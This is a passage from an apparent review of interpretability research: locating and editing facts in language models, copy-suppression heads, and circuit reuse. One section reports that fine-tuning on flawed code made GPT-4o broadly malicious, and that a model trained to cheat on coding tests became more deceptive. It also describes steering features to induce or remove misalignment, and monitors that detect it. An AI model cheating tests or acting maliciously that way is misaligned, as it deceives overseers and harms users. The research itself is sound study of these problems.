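| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

They then tried the edit at other layers and tokens. It worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers. It carried over to paraphrases best at layer 18, close to where the tracing effect peaked. They took this agreement as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

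### Tracing effects and edit success

The agreement is between two averages. Middle layers can be best on average for both tracing and editing even if the tracing result for a particular fact gives no information about where to edit it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) checked this fact by fact, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. ROME and its successor MEMIT edit GPT-J somewhere in layers 4 to 9, but for many of these facts the tracing effect peaked elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

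Hase and colleagues applied ROME to each fact at layer 6, the default, and at eight other layers from 1 to 28. They measured success with a rewrite score, where p is the probability of the new, false answer:

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

An edit that raises p from 0.2 to 0.9 scores 0.875, because it achieves 0.7 of a possible increase of 0.8. The tracing effect was the largest share of the lost probability recovered by restoring a window of five MLP layers at any one token.

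ROME did not work better at layer 6 on facts with a strong tracing effect there, as it should have if tracing were a guide to editing. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and close to zero at most other layers. Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to measure how much of the variance in rewrite scores each factor explained.

| Factors in the regression | Variance explained |
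|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once the layer is known, the tracing effect adds 0.1 percentage points.

These figures make the case look slightly stronger than it is. ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, layer 28, where it failed. The other scores were all so close to the maximum that there was very little variation for tracing to predict, and most of the variance explained by the choice of layer must come from the failure at layer 28.

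The same study contains harder tests, though. Besides ROME, Hase and colleagues used MEMIT, which spreads an update over several layers, and fine-tuning restricted to one layer or to five. They also varied what the edit had to do:

- Tracing reversal: replace the true answer with whatever the model outputs when the subject is noisy.
- Fact erasure: make the true answer less likely.
- Fact amplification: make the true answer more likely.
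- Fact forcing: make the model give the true answer even when the subject is noisy.

Across the 16 combinations of method and task, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. Tracing never explained more than another 3.2 percentage points, although an average of 41.5% was left to explain.

Tracing results were noticeably related to edit success only for fact forcing by fine-tuning, where tracing added about 3 points, compared with at most 1.5 in the other experiments. The effect was statistically significant but small. Fact forcing is the task that most resembles causal tracing, since both start from a noisy subject and try to recover the true answer, and it has little practical use. The main result held for a second dataset, for GPT-2 XL, for other measures of edit success, and when Hase and colleagues localized facts by zeroing activations.

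Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override information stored elsewhere, because every layer adds to the same residual stream. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues make a similar conjecture about the middle layers. If this hypothesis is right, edit success should not depend on where the tracing effect peaks, but neither team established it. Meng and colleagues cite evidence that swapping a transformer's layers has little effect on behaviour, while Hase and colleagues cite evidence that it does great damage, and call their own hypothesis surprising for that reason.

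Tracing did help with the coarser choice of which token to edit, since it pointed to the last token of the subject, where ROME works best on average. Hase and colleagues accept this, but note that nobody had checked that choice for individual facts. They also limit their conclusions to simple facts in short English prompts and to models of up to 6 billion parameters. Some later work has taken the practical advice and tested edits directly. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies ROME to a non-transformer language model, cites the mismatch as another reason to try the edit layer by layer.

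### The best edit at random heads

Researchers also treat a successful edit as evidence that they have found the right location. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tests this inference on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. The paper starts from an existing method, inference-time intervention, which trains a probe on each head to distinguish true answers from false ones, selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes, and adds a "truthful" direction to their outputs while the model writes. Each head's direction is the difference between its average activations on true and false answers.

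The selected heads initially seemed to be better targets for the intervention than random heads. Wang and Veitch repeated the intervention on 16 random sets of 16 heads. The probed heads did far better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸) on a score that combines truthfulness with informativeness, and many of the random sets had no noticeable effect.

But the method uses the same activations to choose the heads and to construct the edit. When a head's activations separate true from false answers poorly, the probe is inaccurate and the direction is noisy, so the edit may fail even if a different edit at that head would work. Because the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the location from the effect of the edit, Wang and Veitch looked for the best possible edit at each set of heads, so that any remaining difference would come from the location.

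They found these edits by training on pairs of truthful and untruthful answers to the same question, with an objective that raises the probability of the truthful answer relative to the other. Each edit adds a vector to the residual stream:

change at a layer = (a · o) W b

Here o contains the outputs of all the layer's heads, and W is the matrix that writes them to the stream. Training adjusts b, which sets the direction of the change, and a, which sets its strength on each input. Wang and Veitch kept b at zero except at the chosen heads. They also ran the same kind of training with all heads available to see how much any edit could achieve.

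The best edits at the 16 probed heads did about as well as training with all heads. The best edits at random sets of 16 heads often did just as well, even though these same sets had looked useless before. Without this second result, the first would be excellent evidence for the location. Wang and Veitch then tried editing 24 random heads one at a time. Five matched full training, and none of the five had an accurate probe.

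In the single-head experiment, only b is confined to the chosen head. The strength of the edit, a · o, depends on every head in the layer, so an edit that writes through one head can still respond to information in the other 31. The experiment therefore shows that truthfulness can be controlled by writing through any one of many heads, but not that each of those heads contains enough information to do so alone.

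Training can also give a head a function it did not have before. Unrestricted alignment maps present the same difficulty, because a flexible enough search succeeds almost anywhere. Success with five heads does not show that the untouched model uses any of them to answer truthfully, or that the probed heads play no part. Edits at the probed heads did slightly better on multiple-choice scores, which compare the probabilities of fixed answers. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may affect what the model "knows" more than what it writes, but they do not regard this as rigorous evidence.

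Their evidence from one model and one behaviour is too narrow to prove that successful edits cannot by themselves support localization, but the underlying argument is sound. If an edit at a random site works equally well, the success of the original edit gives no reason to prefer its site. A team that wants to use an edit as evidence should put the same effort into optimizing edits at random sites of the same size.

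### Edits aimed at fact lookup

So far, the measure of success has been whether the model gives a different answer, or a more truthful one. That test may be too easy to pass, because a model can stop saying that an athlete plays basketball but still retain the information and output it when the question is worded differently.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) tests two ways of choosing where to edit a model, using Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. The first, output tracing, includes causal tracing and attribution patching, and ranks components by their effect on the answer. Guo and colleagues expected it to favour components that extract a fact already present in the residual stream and format it as an answer. The second looks for the MLP blocks that add the fact to the residual stream, a stage they call fact lookup.

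For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained probes to predict the sport at each layer and chose the layers where accuracy rose quickly. This followed an earlier attempt by Neel Nanda and others to explain fact lookup neuron by neuron. CounterFact has too many possible answers for such probes, so they used path patching instead. They first found the components that directly affect the answer, then the MLP blocks that affect it most through those components.

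They fine-tuned only the chosen components so that the model would give the new answers, and also trained on other facts and general text to limit side effects. The fact-lookup, output-tracing and random selections had the same number of parameters. For other comparisons, they trained the whole model, all its MLP blocks or a random selection of MLP blocks.

Guo and colleagues found the largest differences when they trained models to associate a set of athletes with new sports, then tested them with multiple-choice questions, a format not used in training. Models edited at the fact-lookup layers chose the new sport more than 40 percentage points more often than models edited anywhere else. Editing random MLP blocks did not produce this result. Fact-lookup edits also generalized best to paraphrases and multiple-choice questions on CounterFact. Most of the methods did about equally well, though,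 when the task was to change the answer for every athlete in one sport.

Guo and colleagues also tried to recover the old facts by retraining the edited models on half of them and testing on the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the untrained half after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after fact-lookup edits. The test was informative on only one task, because relearning was easy after every kind of edit when all the changed athletes shared a sport, and too hard after every kind of edit on CounterFact.

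Probe results were similar. A probe could still recover the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly after edits guided by output tracing, but it did so less often after fact-lookup edits than after edits using any other method. I give this result less weight than the others because Guo and colleagues had used probes for the same property to choose the layers.

These findings are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues. Editing any of many layers can change the answer to a prompt, and the size of a tracing effect is a poor guide to which layer is best. Whether the change holds under new questions and retraining seems to depend more on where the edit is made. Knowing which stage of recall a component belongs to helped Guo and colleagues choose that location. They therefore had both a localization result and a rough account of the components' roles, although that account left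 open how individual neurons look up a fact.

### Where a capability is held and where its effects converge

A component can have a large patching effect because it passes on a signal that other components produced. Suppose instruction tuning changes a neuron in layer 3 so that it signals "write in capitals", and an unchanged head in layer 14 passes the signal on. Copying the head's activation from the tuned model into the base model also copies the signal, so the head looks important. Copying the head's weights has no effect, because tuning didn't change them and the base model still lacks the signal.

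Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, an April preprint, turned this difference into a method. They took a base model and its instruction-tuned version, copied one component's weights from the tuned model into the base model, and ran the result on the same input. They measured how far the base model's internal state moved in a direction associated with following the instruction:

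weight-patching effect = (F_patched − F_base) / (F_tuned − F_base)

F is the similarity between the activations at a chosen layer and that direction. They then did the same with activations instead of weights.

The main example was an instruction to answer entirely in capital letters, given to Llama-3.2-3B. Patching activations picked out mostly attention heads in the middle layers, while patching weights picked out mostly neurons in the early layers, with little overlap between the two sets. Ablating a few of the heads badly damaged performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of it. The neurons did better in both tests, which supports the view that the signal starts in the early neurons and converges on the heads.

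Sun and colleagues also traced which neurons supplied the top 20 heads, and found that weight patching had also selected about 35% of them on average. This overlap is weaker confirmation than it seems, because for individual neurons both rankings multiply the same weight changes by a slope, so some agreement is expected.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether the locations were useful for changing a model. Copying only the top 5% of head and neuron parameters into the base model restored a substantial part of its ability to follow instructions, and parameters selected by weight patching consistently did better than those selected by activation patching. They also used the weight-patching scores to merge models specialised in code, mathematics and instructions. The merged models had the best average score in three of four combinations, but we can't confidently credit the localization method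 for the gain because they did not report merging with activation-patching scores or random ones.

The method needs two versions of a model and locates only what differs between them. Its main results cover six kinds of instruction, chosen because the researchers could find a reliable direction for each. Copying in weights that training has already produced is also easier than editing in a new behaviour. Tuning may just happen to have put the capability in the early neurons, when other parts of the model would have worked as well.

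### Three notions of localization

Much of this dispute comes from using "localization" for several different findings. A survey posted as a preprint in August 2026 separates three. Localization is representational if the information can be read from a small set of units. It is causal if intervening on a small set of units changes the behaviour in a specified way. It is editable if updating a small region of the model's own weights changes the knowledge as intended without affecting unrelated knowledge.

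Each needs its own evidence, and several common inferences between them have failed in at least one experiment.

| From | To | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Editable | In Hase and colleagues' tests, tracing effects barely predicted where edits would work |
| Editable | Causal | Wang and Veitch found equally good edits at random heads, so success did not identify the heads the model normally uses |
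| Representational | Editable | None of the five best single heads that Wang and Veitch found had an accurate probe |

(Wang and Veitch's edits belong under "editable" because each is equivalent to a small change in a layer's output weights.) Representational localization does not imply causal localization, because probes can read information that the model does not use.

The three notions may still be related, even though the inference failed in one experiment. Guo and colleagues used probes to choose where to edit and did well, perhaps because of the signal they looked for. Inference-time intervention selects the heads where a probe is most accurate, but accuracy can stay high long after the model has written the information. Guo and colleagues selected the layers where accuracy was rising, which is a better sign of where the model writes it.

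Most of the direct comparisons the survey found were between causal and editable localization, and the fewest were between representational and editable localization. It found no study that had rigorously measured all three together, though that depends on its choice of 96 papers. Even if the survey's count is incomplete, a team can use the distinction between the three kinds of localization to identify which experiment it still has to run.

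### Editing as a reason for a follow-up study

A localization result can be correct even if it doesn't show where to edit the model. GPT-J may normally retrieve a certain fact around layer 17, as tracing indicates, even if an edit at layer 6 can override it. The edit's success is no reason for a team studying how the model retrieves the fact to abandon layer 17.

The case for a follow-up study is much weaker when a team wants to change the model. In edits that replaced simple facts, the choice of layer predicted success far better than tracing did, although many studies have assumed that knowing more about a location will lead to better edits there. For such edits, trying several layers is therefore quicker and more reliable than a follow-up study. The team can choose the layer on one set of facts and check it on another, including paraphrases and similar subjects.

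The exception with the best evidence is removing information so that it does not return. On some tasks, it made a large difference to know which components look a fact up and which only extract it. Researchers identified these roles with probes at each layer or two rounds of path patching, which is much less work than explaining what every neuron does. A team trying to remove information permanently has reason to study the components' roles, and can stop once it knows which stage to edit.

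## Follow-up studies that explained more

Some teams have studied the components they located and found things they could not have learned from a patching score. One team studied a single attention head in GPT-2 Small, another studied learned features that can make a model broadly malicious, and a third studied heads that let a model report changes to its own activations.

### What head 10.7 does

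Patching located the two Negative Name Movers in the indirect object circuit but didn't explain why a model would have heads that work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues suggested that the heads hedge the model's predictions, which lowers its loss when it is wrong. Other researchers had found heads that work against the right answer in an unrelated task, continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens. Head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7), one of the two Negative Name Movers, had the strongest negative effect of any head in GPT-2 Small on both tasks, which suggested that its function was more general than either task could show.

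McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied the head on ordinary web text and found that it mainly suppresses copying. When earlier components predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends back to that word and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier components predict a second "love", and the head suppresses it, which makes "war" more likely. In the indirect object task, the Name Movers predict "Mary", which is already in the prompt. The head suppresses that too, and looks harmful there only because "Mary" happens to be the correct answer.

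They tested this account on the head's weights. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token made its logit one of the ten that fell most. For 95.7%, a prediction of the token matched its key better than any other token's key. On real text, in 78% of the cases where the head attended strongly to a word, that word was among the ten most suppressed.

To measure how much of the head this explains, they removed everything it does except copy suppression. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part that lowered the attended token's own logit. They then compared this stripped-down head with a full ablation:

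share explained = 1 − D_stripped / D_ablated

D is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predicted probabilities move from their normal values. If ablating the head gives a divergence of 0.100 and reducing it to copy suppression alone gives 0.023, copy suppression explains 77% of the head's effect. The actual figure, averaged over web text, was 76.9%.

The 77% figure covers only head 10.7's direct effect on the output, not its influence on later heads, and it depends on the measure. McDougall and colleagues got 82% for the head's net effect on the model's loss, but 45% when they did not let helpful and harmful changes cancel. The stripped-down head also kept its real attention weights. When they recomputed its attention from the predicted words alone, they recovered 25% of the effect, or 61% after adding fitted corrections for every token. Similar ablations also preserved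 more than half of the effect of many other late heads, so a score of 50% is weak evidence for copy suppression. Head 10.7 still scored highest, so copy suppression is a good description of its main role, but "77% explained" overstates how well anyone understands it.

The explanation also changed the account of the original circuit. Wang and colleagues found that ablating the Name Movers barely reduced the margin, and they credited backup heads. But if Negative Name Movers suppress whatever the Name Movers predict, ablating the Name Movers should leave the negative heads less to suppress, which alone should raise the margin. McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later component's contribution changed after the ablation, and found that the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair. The backup heads compensate differently, by attending more to a name once the Name Movers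 stop copying it.

The researchers only speculate about why models form such heads, and they cannot say exactly when or how strongly copy suppression operates. In the indirect object task, the head's attention depends slightly more on some other part of its input than on the predicted word, and they do not know what that part represents. They found similar heads in GPT-2 Medium and weaker ones in Pythia, but did not give a mechanistic account of either.

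### The same circuit in another task

A circuit for one kind of sentence is of limited interest if the model uses different parts for every task. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) tested whether a second task also uses the indirect object circuit. The prompt in this task lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one. GPT-2 Small does this badly, so they used GPT-2 Medium, after first confirming that it has a similar circuit for indirect objects.

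Keeping the 2% most important heads for each of the indirect object and colour tasks gave 32 heads in all, and 25 of these (78%) were important for both. In both tasks, the same late heads copied the answer, and many of the same early heads detected the repeated word. The main difference was in the heads between these. In the indirect object task, inhibition heads (called S-Inhibition heads in GPT-2 Small) steer the copying heads away from the wrong name. In the colour task, three other heads instead point the copying heads towards the right object.

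High overlap between circuits could mean only that some heads matter for almost everything, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found for circuits made of whole components. Merullo and colleagues point out that the greater-number circuit in GPT-2 Small shares essentially no heads with the indirect object circuit. Their prediction about how to correct the model's mistakes is stronger evidence.

GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three listed colours, but it was right only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all the colours, including the right one. If these heads work as they do in the indirect object task, making them attend to the two wrong colours should reduce the copying heads' attention to those colours. The researchers forced this attention pattern on the three inhibition heads and one negative head.

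| Heads redirected to the wrong colours | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative head only | 78.1% |
| Inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| Both | 93.7% |

The researchers had to specify which colours were wrong, so the intervention does not improve the model's own ability to do the task. The negative head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so its share of the improvement is unsurprising. The effect on the copying heads is more informative. As predicted, redirecting the inhibition heads made the copying heads attend less to the wrong colours, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The researchers could therefore use an analysis of names in a smaller model to predict how particular heads would interact in a task about colours.

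Merullo and colleagues do not know why the inhibition heads fail to find the wrong colours unaided. They speculate that information about which object the question concerns arrives too late in the network. One successful case also does not mean that circuits usually transfer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cites this study and a 2024 study by Nainani and others, who varied the indirect object prompts and found that the model reused the circuit with extra input connections. It concludes that researchers should not assume either that a circuit will be reused in a new setting or that it won't.

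### Features behind emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws and found that it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. The training data does not readily explain why such narrow training would have such broad effects, so Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for what had changed inside the model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Each feature has its own direction in the model's activations.

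Their dictionary had 2.1 million features, taken from a middle layer. They narrowed these down in two stages:

1. They ran the model on 44 prompts that might elicit malicious answers, before and after fine-tuning on bad data, and kept the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most.
2. They added each feature's direction to the original model's activations, which is called steering. They kept the ten features that produced the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.

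Steering worked in both directions: adding the features made the original GPT-4o malicious, and subtracting them made the fine-tuned models less so.

The team then read the texts that activated each feature. The strongest feature responded to quotations from morally dubious characters and to prompts that ask a chatbot to play an unrestricted persona, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others responded to sarcasm. The researchers propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, so the model also acquires the rest of their behaviour. References to personas such as a "bad boy" also appeared in the written reasoning of some reasoning models that the team had rewarded for bad advice, which fits this account.

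The toxic persona feature was promising as an early warning of misalignment. Its activation separated all the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones. It rose substantially when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the model still scored 0% on the main misalignment test. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests. That model also scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but it was more deceptive on others.

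These cases do not give a false alarm rate, which anyone using the feature as a monitor would need. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) evaluates a similar monitor based on a single "evil" direction. Two versions had a false alarm rate of 8.4% and missed 14.7% and 16.6% of the cases they should have caught. The direction carried a strong signal, but a monitor that combined seven traits balanced the two kinds of error better.

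The features were less useful for repair. Steering against them reduced misalignment, but the OpenAI team's practical remedy was more fine-tuning, which did not require knowing that the features existed. Misalignment fell to 0.1% after 35 training steps on secure code, and training on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) uses localization more directly by penalising changes in a small set of such features during fine-tuning, and reports that this reduces misalignment.

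### Replications and open questions in 2026

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search in four open models. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of each model on harmful advice and another on good advice from the same field, so that changes due to the subject matter would cancel when the two were compared. They then read descriptions of the features that had changed most, chose about 30 per model, and steered the models with them.

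| Model | Features tried | Features that caused misalignment | Highest rate from steering | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16% | 25% |

Reassuringly, in the three smaller models, features drawn at random from the 200 whose activation had risen most caused misalignment in at most 0.2% of answers on average, compared with 2% to 5% for the chosen ones. But the size of a feature's rise did not predict how well it worked for steering. A team that studied features in order of that ranking would have wasted much of its time, and reading the features' descriptions first worked much better.

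The features that caused the most misalignment were also not always the ones that could remove it. In Qwen and Gemma 2, steering against the strongest feature failed to repair the fine-tuned models across all the fields tested. A feature can therefore be enough to produce the behaviour even if fine-tuning did not rely on it. Some repairs worked by strengthening features that fine-tuning had weakened. In Llama, strengthening one such feature, related to the model's role as an assistant, reduced misalignment after medical training from 23% to under 2%.

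Vetter and colleagues then tested where the features come from. They searched a million web documents for those that activated the features most, and found documents about villains, domination and coercion, as the persona account would suggest. The account also predicts that fine-tuning on these documents would produce misalignment, but it did not do so reliably, even after the researchers recast them as questions and answers. Fine-tuning on synthetic question-and-answer pairs based on the same documents produced misalignment at rates of up to 10%, more than pairs based on random documents did. The subject matter therefore has some effect, but the persona account does not yet explain why the format or the machine-written style matters so much.

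*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) looked for the persona before any bad training took place. It gave Qwen2.5-14B identical answers, preceded by a description of the speaker as either reckless or cautious. The differences in activations between the two conditions gave a small set of directions for each of four fields, and these sets overlapped far more than random ones would. Removing the directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding the persona directions to the original model raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%.

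This supports the idea that fine-tuning draws on something already in the model. But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data. The intervention might therefore prevent broad misalignment by blocking that learning, in which case it is little evidence of how the narrow behaviour generalises. Nadaf also found that editing the weights after fine-tuning did not remove the tendency, and all the results come from one model.

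Conditions were favourable for the OpenAI team because they already knew the behaviour, could measure it easily, and were comparing a model before and after brief training. They say that understanding how the features interact to produce behaviour may require work on circuits.

### Gate and router heads in introspection

When researchers add a direction representing a concept to a model's activations, the model sometimes reports that something has changed, even though the prompt is the same. Macar and others had previously traced such reports to early features that suppress a default answer of "no". They used a trained approximation of the model and a second model to judge free-form replies. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (September 2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues wanted a test that needed neither the approximation nor the judge.

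Their prompt contains ten labelled tokens. The researchers add a concept's direction at one of them, or add nothing, and the model must name the affected position or answer "none". They score only its first output token. Averaged over six kinds of label, Qwen3-4B named the right position 54% of the time, Llama-3.1-8B 44% and Gemma-3-12B 66%, where guessing among the positions would give 10%. These figures come from concepts selected because the model did well on them in earlier trials. When nothing had been added, Qwen and Gemma correctly answered "none" nearly 90% of the time, but Llama did so only 63% of the time.

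Comparing activations across layers gave the first localization result. Activations in the middle layers differed between runs in which the model would name a position and runs in which it would answer "none". Information about which position was affected appeared suddenly at a later layer. This suggested that separate components might determine whether the model reports a change and where it says the change is.

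For the first role, Zou and colleagues used training to select 32 middle-layer heads. Copying these heads' outputs from a run with an added concept into a normal run made the model name a position. They selected another set the same way, and copying its outputs from a normal run into a run with an added concept had the opposite effect. They call both sets gate heads. For the second role, they patched heads one at a time to find those that reduced accuracy most. Only one or two heads in each model stood out, and these router heads were all at the layer where position information appeared.

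A head that affects accuracy could belong to either group, so the researchers needed interventions to separate the roles. First they forced the router heads to attend next to a token other than the one they had changed. The model's most common answer became the new position, although the effect was weaker in Gemma. Then they gave the router heads information about a changed position while holding the gate heads at their normal values. The model still tended to answer "none".

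The most informative experiment combined activations from different runs. It started from a normal run and replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from a run with the concept at one position, and the router heads' outputs with those from a run with the concept at another position. If the two sets of heads have separate roles, the model should output the concept's position from the run that supplied the router heads' outputs.

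| Answer | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router heads' position | 38.0% | 37.8% | 40.1% |
| Gate heads' position | 2.9% | 3.2% | 4.9% |
| One of the other eight positions | 9% | 33% | 16% |
| "None" | 50% | 26% | 39% |

(The last two rows follow from the average rate that the study gives for each remaining position.) The gate heads' position hardly affected the answer. The router heads' position was the most common choice in every model, but in Llama it made up only about half of the positions named, so something else must contribute there. Zou and colleagues accept that both groups of heads can affect how often the model reports a change, so their roles are not fully separate.

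Several controls make simpler explanations less likely. Adding random directions of the same size left accuracy below chance, so the model was not just responding to a large disturbance. Naming the concept in the prompt without changing the activations also gave low accuracy. The researchers chose the heads using digits as labels, then tested them with letters and words, on new concepts and new tokens. Trained selections of gate heads also had larger effects than random sets from the same layers. This last comparison somewhat favours the trained selections, because the researchers optimized them but not the random sets. Wang and Veitch identified the same problem with edits. Trained selections from other layers would be a fairer comparison.

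Once the heads' roles were known, the researchers could study why the models report some concepts better than others. Even a large change in a key can have no effect on attention if it is at right angles to the query. For well-reported concepts, the main change in the keys was only 1.08 to 1.22 times as large as for poorly reported ones, but the query responded to it 1.20 to 1.80 times as strongly. The difference in reporting seems to depend more on how well the change aligns with the gate heads' queries than on its size. The researchers did not manipulate this alignment directly, so that part of the explanation is still a correlation. They did show that a few leading parts of the gate heads' outputs matter causally, because removing them reduced position reports by almost as much as removing the whole contribution from changed values.

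Zou and colleagues suggest monitoring gate heads to tell whether a model has detected an edit to its activations, but they have not built such a monitor. They also leave open what the MLP blocks contribute and whether the same heads matter when a model describes a change in its own words. Critics argue that a model's report of an edit could be generic anomaly detection. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change can count as introspection, so finding the heads does not settle whether to call the ability introspection.

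### What the teams could see beforehand

Each team began with an observation that the location did not explain and that had more than one plausible explanation. Head 10.7 reduced the model's preference for the right answer in two unrelated tasks, which might have been hedging or a side effect of something more general. Training on flawed code made a model broadly malicious. In the introspection task, information about whether something had changed appeared at different layers from information about where it had changed. The researchers could therefore say, before running a further experiment, which explanations it would distinguish.

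The researchers could also measure the behaviour with little compute, using a logit margin, a fixed set of prompts with an automatic grader, or a single output token. This made it practical to test a thousand features or every head. The resulting list of candidates was short enough to study closely, and the most detailed explanation is of a single head. Thirty-two gate heads were too many to study in that detail, and most of what researchers know about them concerns the group as a whole.

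Evidence of effects in both directions was available early for the persona features and the gate heads. For head 10.7, the useful sign was that it recurred across tasks. A high rank in the first scan was less useful, at least for the persona features, because it did not predict which of them would steer the model.

None of this shows how likely a follow-up study is to succeed. Published successes are a selected sample, since a team that spends months on an attention head and finds no clear function has little to publish. Failed follow-ups may also have started with a puzzling result, a measure that was easy to compute and a short list of candidates. If most did, these advantages would make a study easier to run but no more likely to explain anything.

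## Follow-up studies that stalled or were not needed

A few teams have described a follow-up study that stalled, or a question they answered without one. They give three reasons to stop: the located effect does not replicate, the team struggles to explain the components at the next level of detail, or a method that takes less work answers the question. A team can check for replication and for easier methods before it commits to a long study, but it usually finds out that the components are hard to explain only after months of work.

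### How Pythia looks up an athlete's sport

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain neuron by neuron how a language model recalls a fact. They wanted to study a case of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so that each feature involves many neurons and each neuron takes part in many features. Most circuits explained by then used a few attention heads, and researchers had no good way to study a computation spread over thousands of neurons.

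The study used prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. It included only athletes for whom the model, Pythia 2.8B, gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. The model has to recognise the whole name, since many other people are called Michael or Jordan.

A Google DeepMind team successfully used path patching to find the components that directly affect the model's answer. A few attention heads had most of the effect, and they mostly read from the last token of the athlete's name, so the model had already identified the sport there. The team then simplified the model step by step and measured how often it still chose the right sport.

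| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full model | 100% |
| Layers from 16 onwards replaced by a linear readout built from one head's weights | 98% |
| Text before the name and attention from layer 2 onwards also removed | Up to 94% |
| Same, but reading the sport after layer 6 | 85% |

When a name has two tokens, the early layers do little more than add a vector for the first name to a vector for the surname. Five MLP blocks, in layers 2 to 6, then turn this sum into a representation from which a linear readout can recover the sport. Accuracy rose gradually with each block, so layer 6 was a convenient stopping point rather than a natural boundary. Even so, the follow-up study had an unusually good start, because the team knew what went into the five blocks, what came out, and that little else in the model mattered.

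### Two hypotheses about the lookup

The simplest hypothesis was that individual neurons detect whole names. For example, a neuron could compute ReLU(is_Michael + is_Jordan − 1), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Its output is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for Michael Smith or Keith Jordan. Google DeepMind tested a version in which many such neurons work independently, and each outputs every fact the model has stored about the people whose names it detects. Three predictions followed from this version, and all of them failed.

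- The five blocks should work in parallel, so cutting the connections between them should do little harm. Replacing what one block passes to another with an average significantly reduced performance, especially for connections from the block in layer 2.
- The same neurons should matter for every fact about a person. The researchers ablated neurons one at a time while the model recalled nine facts about Michael Jordan. A neuron's effect on one fact said almost nothing about its effect on another, except for two facts that were both years.
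- The neurons that feed the output should combine the first name and surname themselves. Most of the combining had already happened before the signal reached them.

To measure the combining, the researchers compared a neuron's average activation E on four kinds of name:

excess = E(Michael Jordan) − E(Michael, other surname) − E(other first name, Jordan) + E(both names different)

If a neuron just adds separate contributions from the two names, the excess is 0. For a neuron that responds only to the full name, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and for one that responds to either name, it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. A neuron's own activation function produced a median of about 23% of the excess. The researchers caution that this experiment involved many subjective choices, but the other two tests suggest the same conclusion.

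The next hypothesis, called "hash and lookup", was that the early blocks scramble the names so that two people who share a surname no longer look alike, and the later blocks look up the sport from the scrambled version.

There is good reason to expect some scrambling. Suppose a neuron fires when the contributions of a first name and a surname sum to more than a threshold θ. If it fires for both of the basketball players Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, the contributions of all four names add up to more than 2θ. Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan use the same four names, so the neuron must also fire for at least one of them.

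If the early blocks only scrambled their input, their behaviour would not depend on what the model knows, and a probe for the sport should perform at chance in those blocks and improve suddenly once the lookup begins. Instead, the probe's accuracy improved fairly smoothly, although there was a larger step between layers 4 and 5. The early blocks also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones. However, most of the blocks went 60–70% of the way towards completely breaking the additive structure, as the hypothesis predicts.

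A weaker version of the hypothesis, in which the early blocks scramble names and also add some information about the sport, fits all these results. The team found this version extremely hard to falsify. One researcher was excited by an experiment that seemed to support it, then realised the result would look much the same if it were false.

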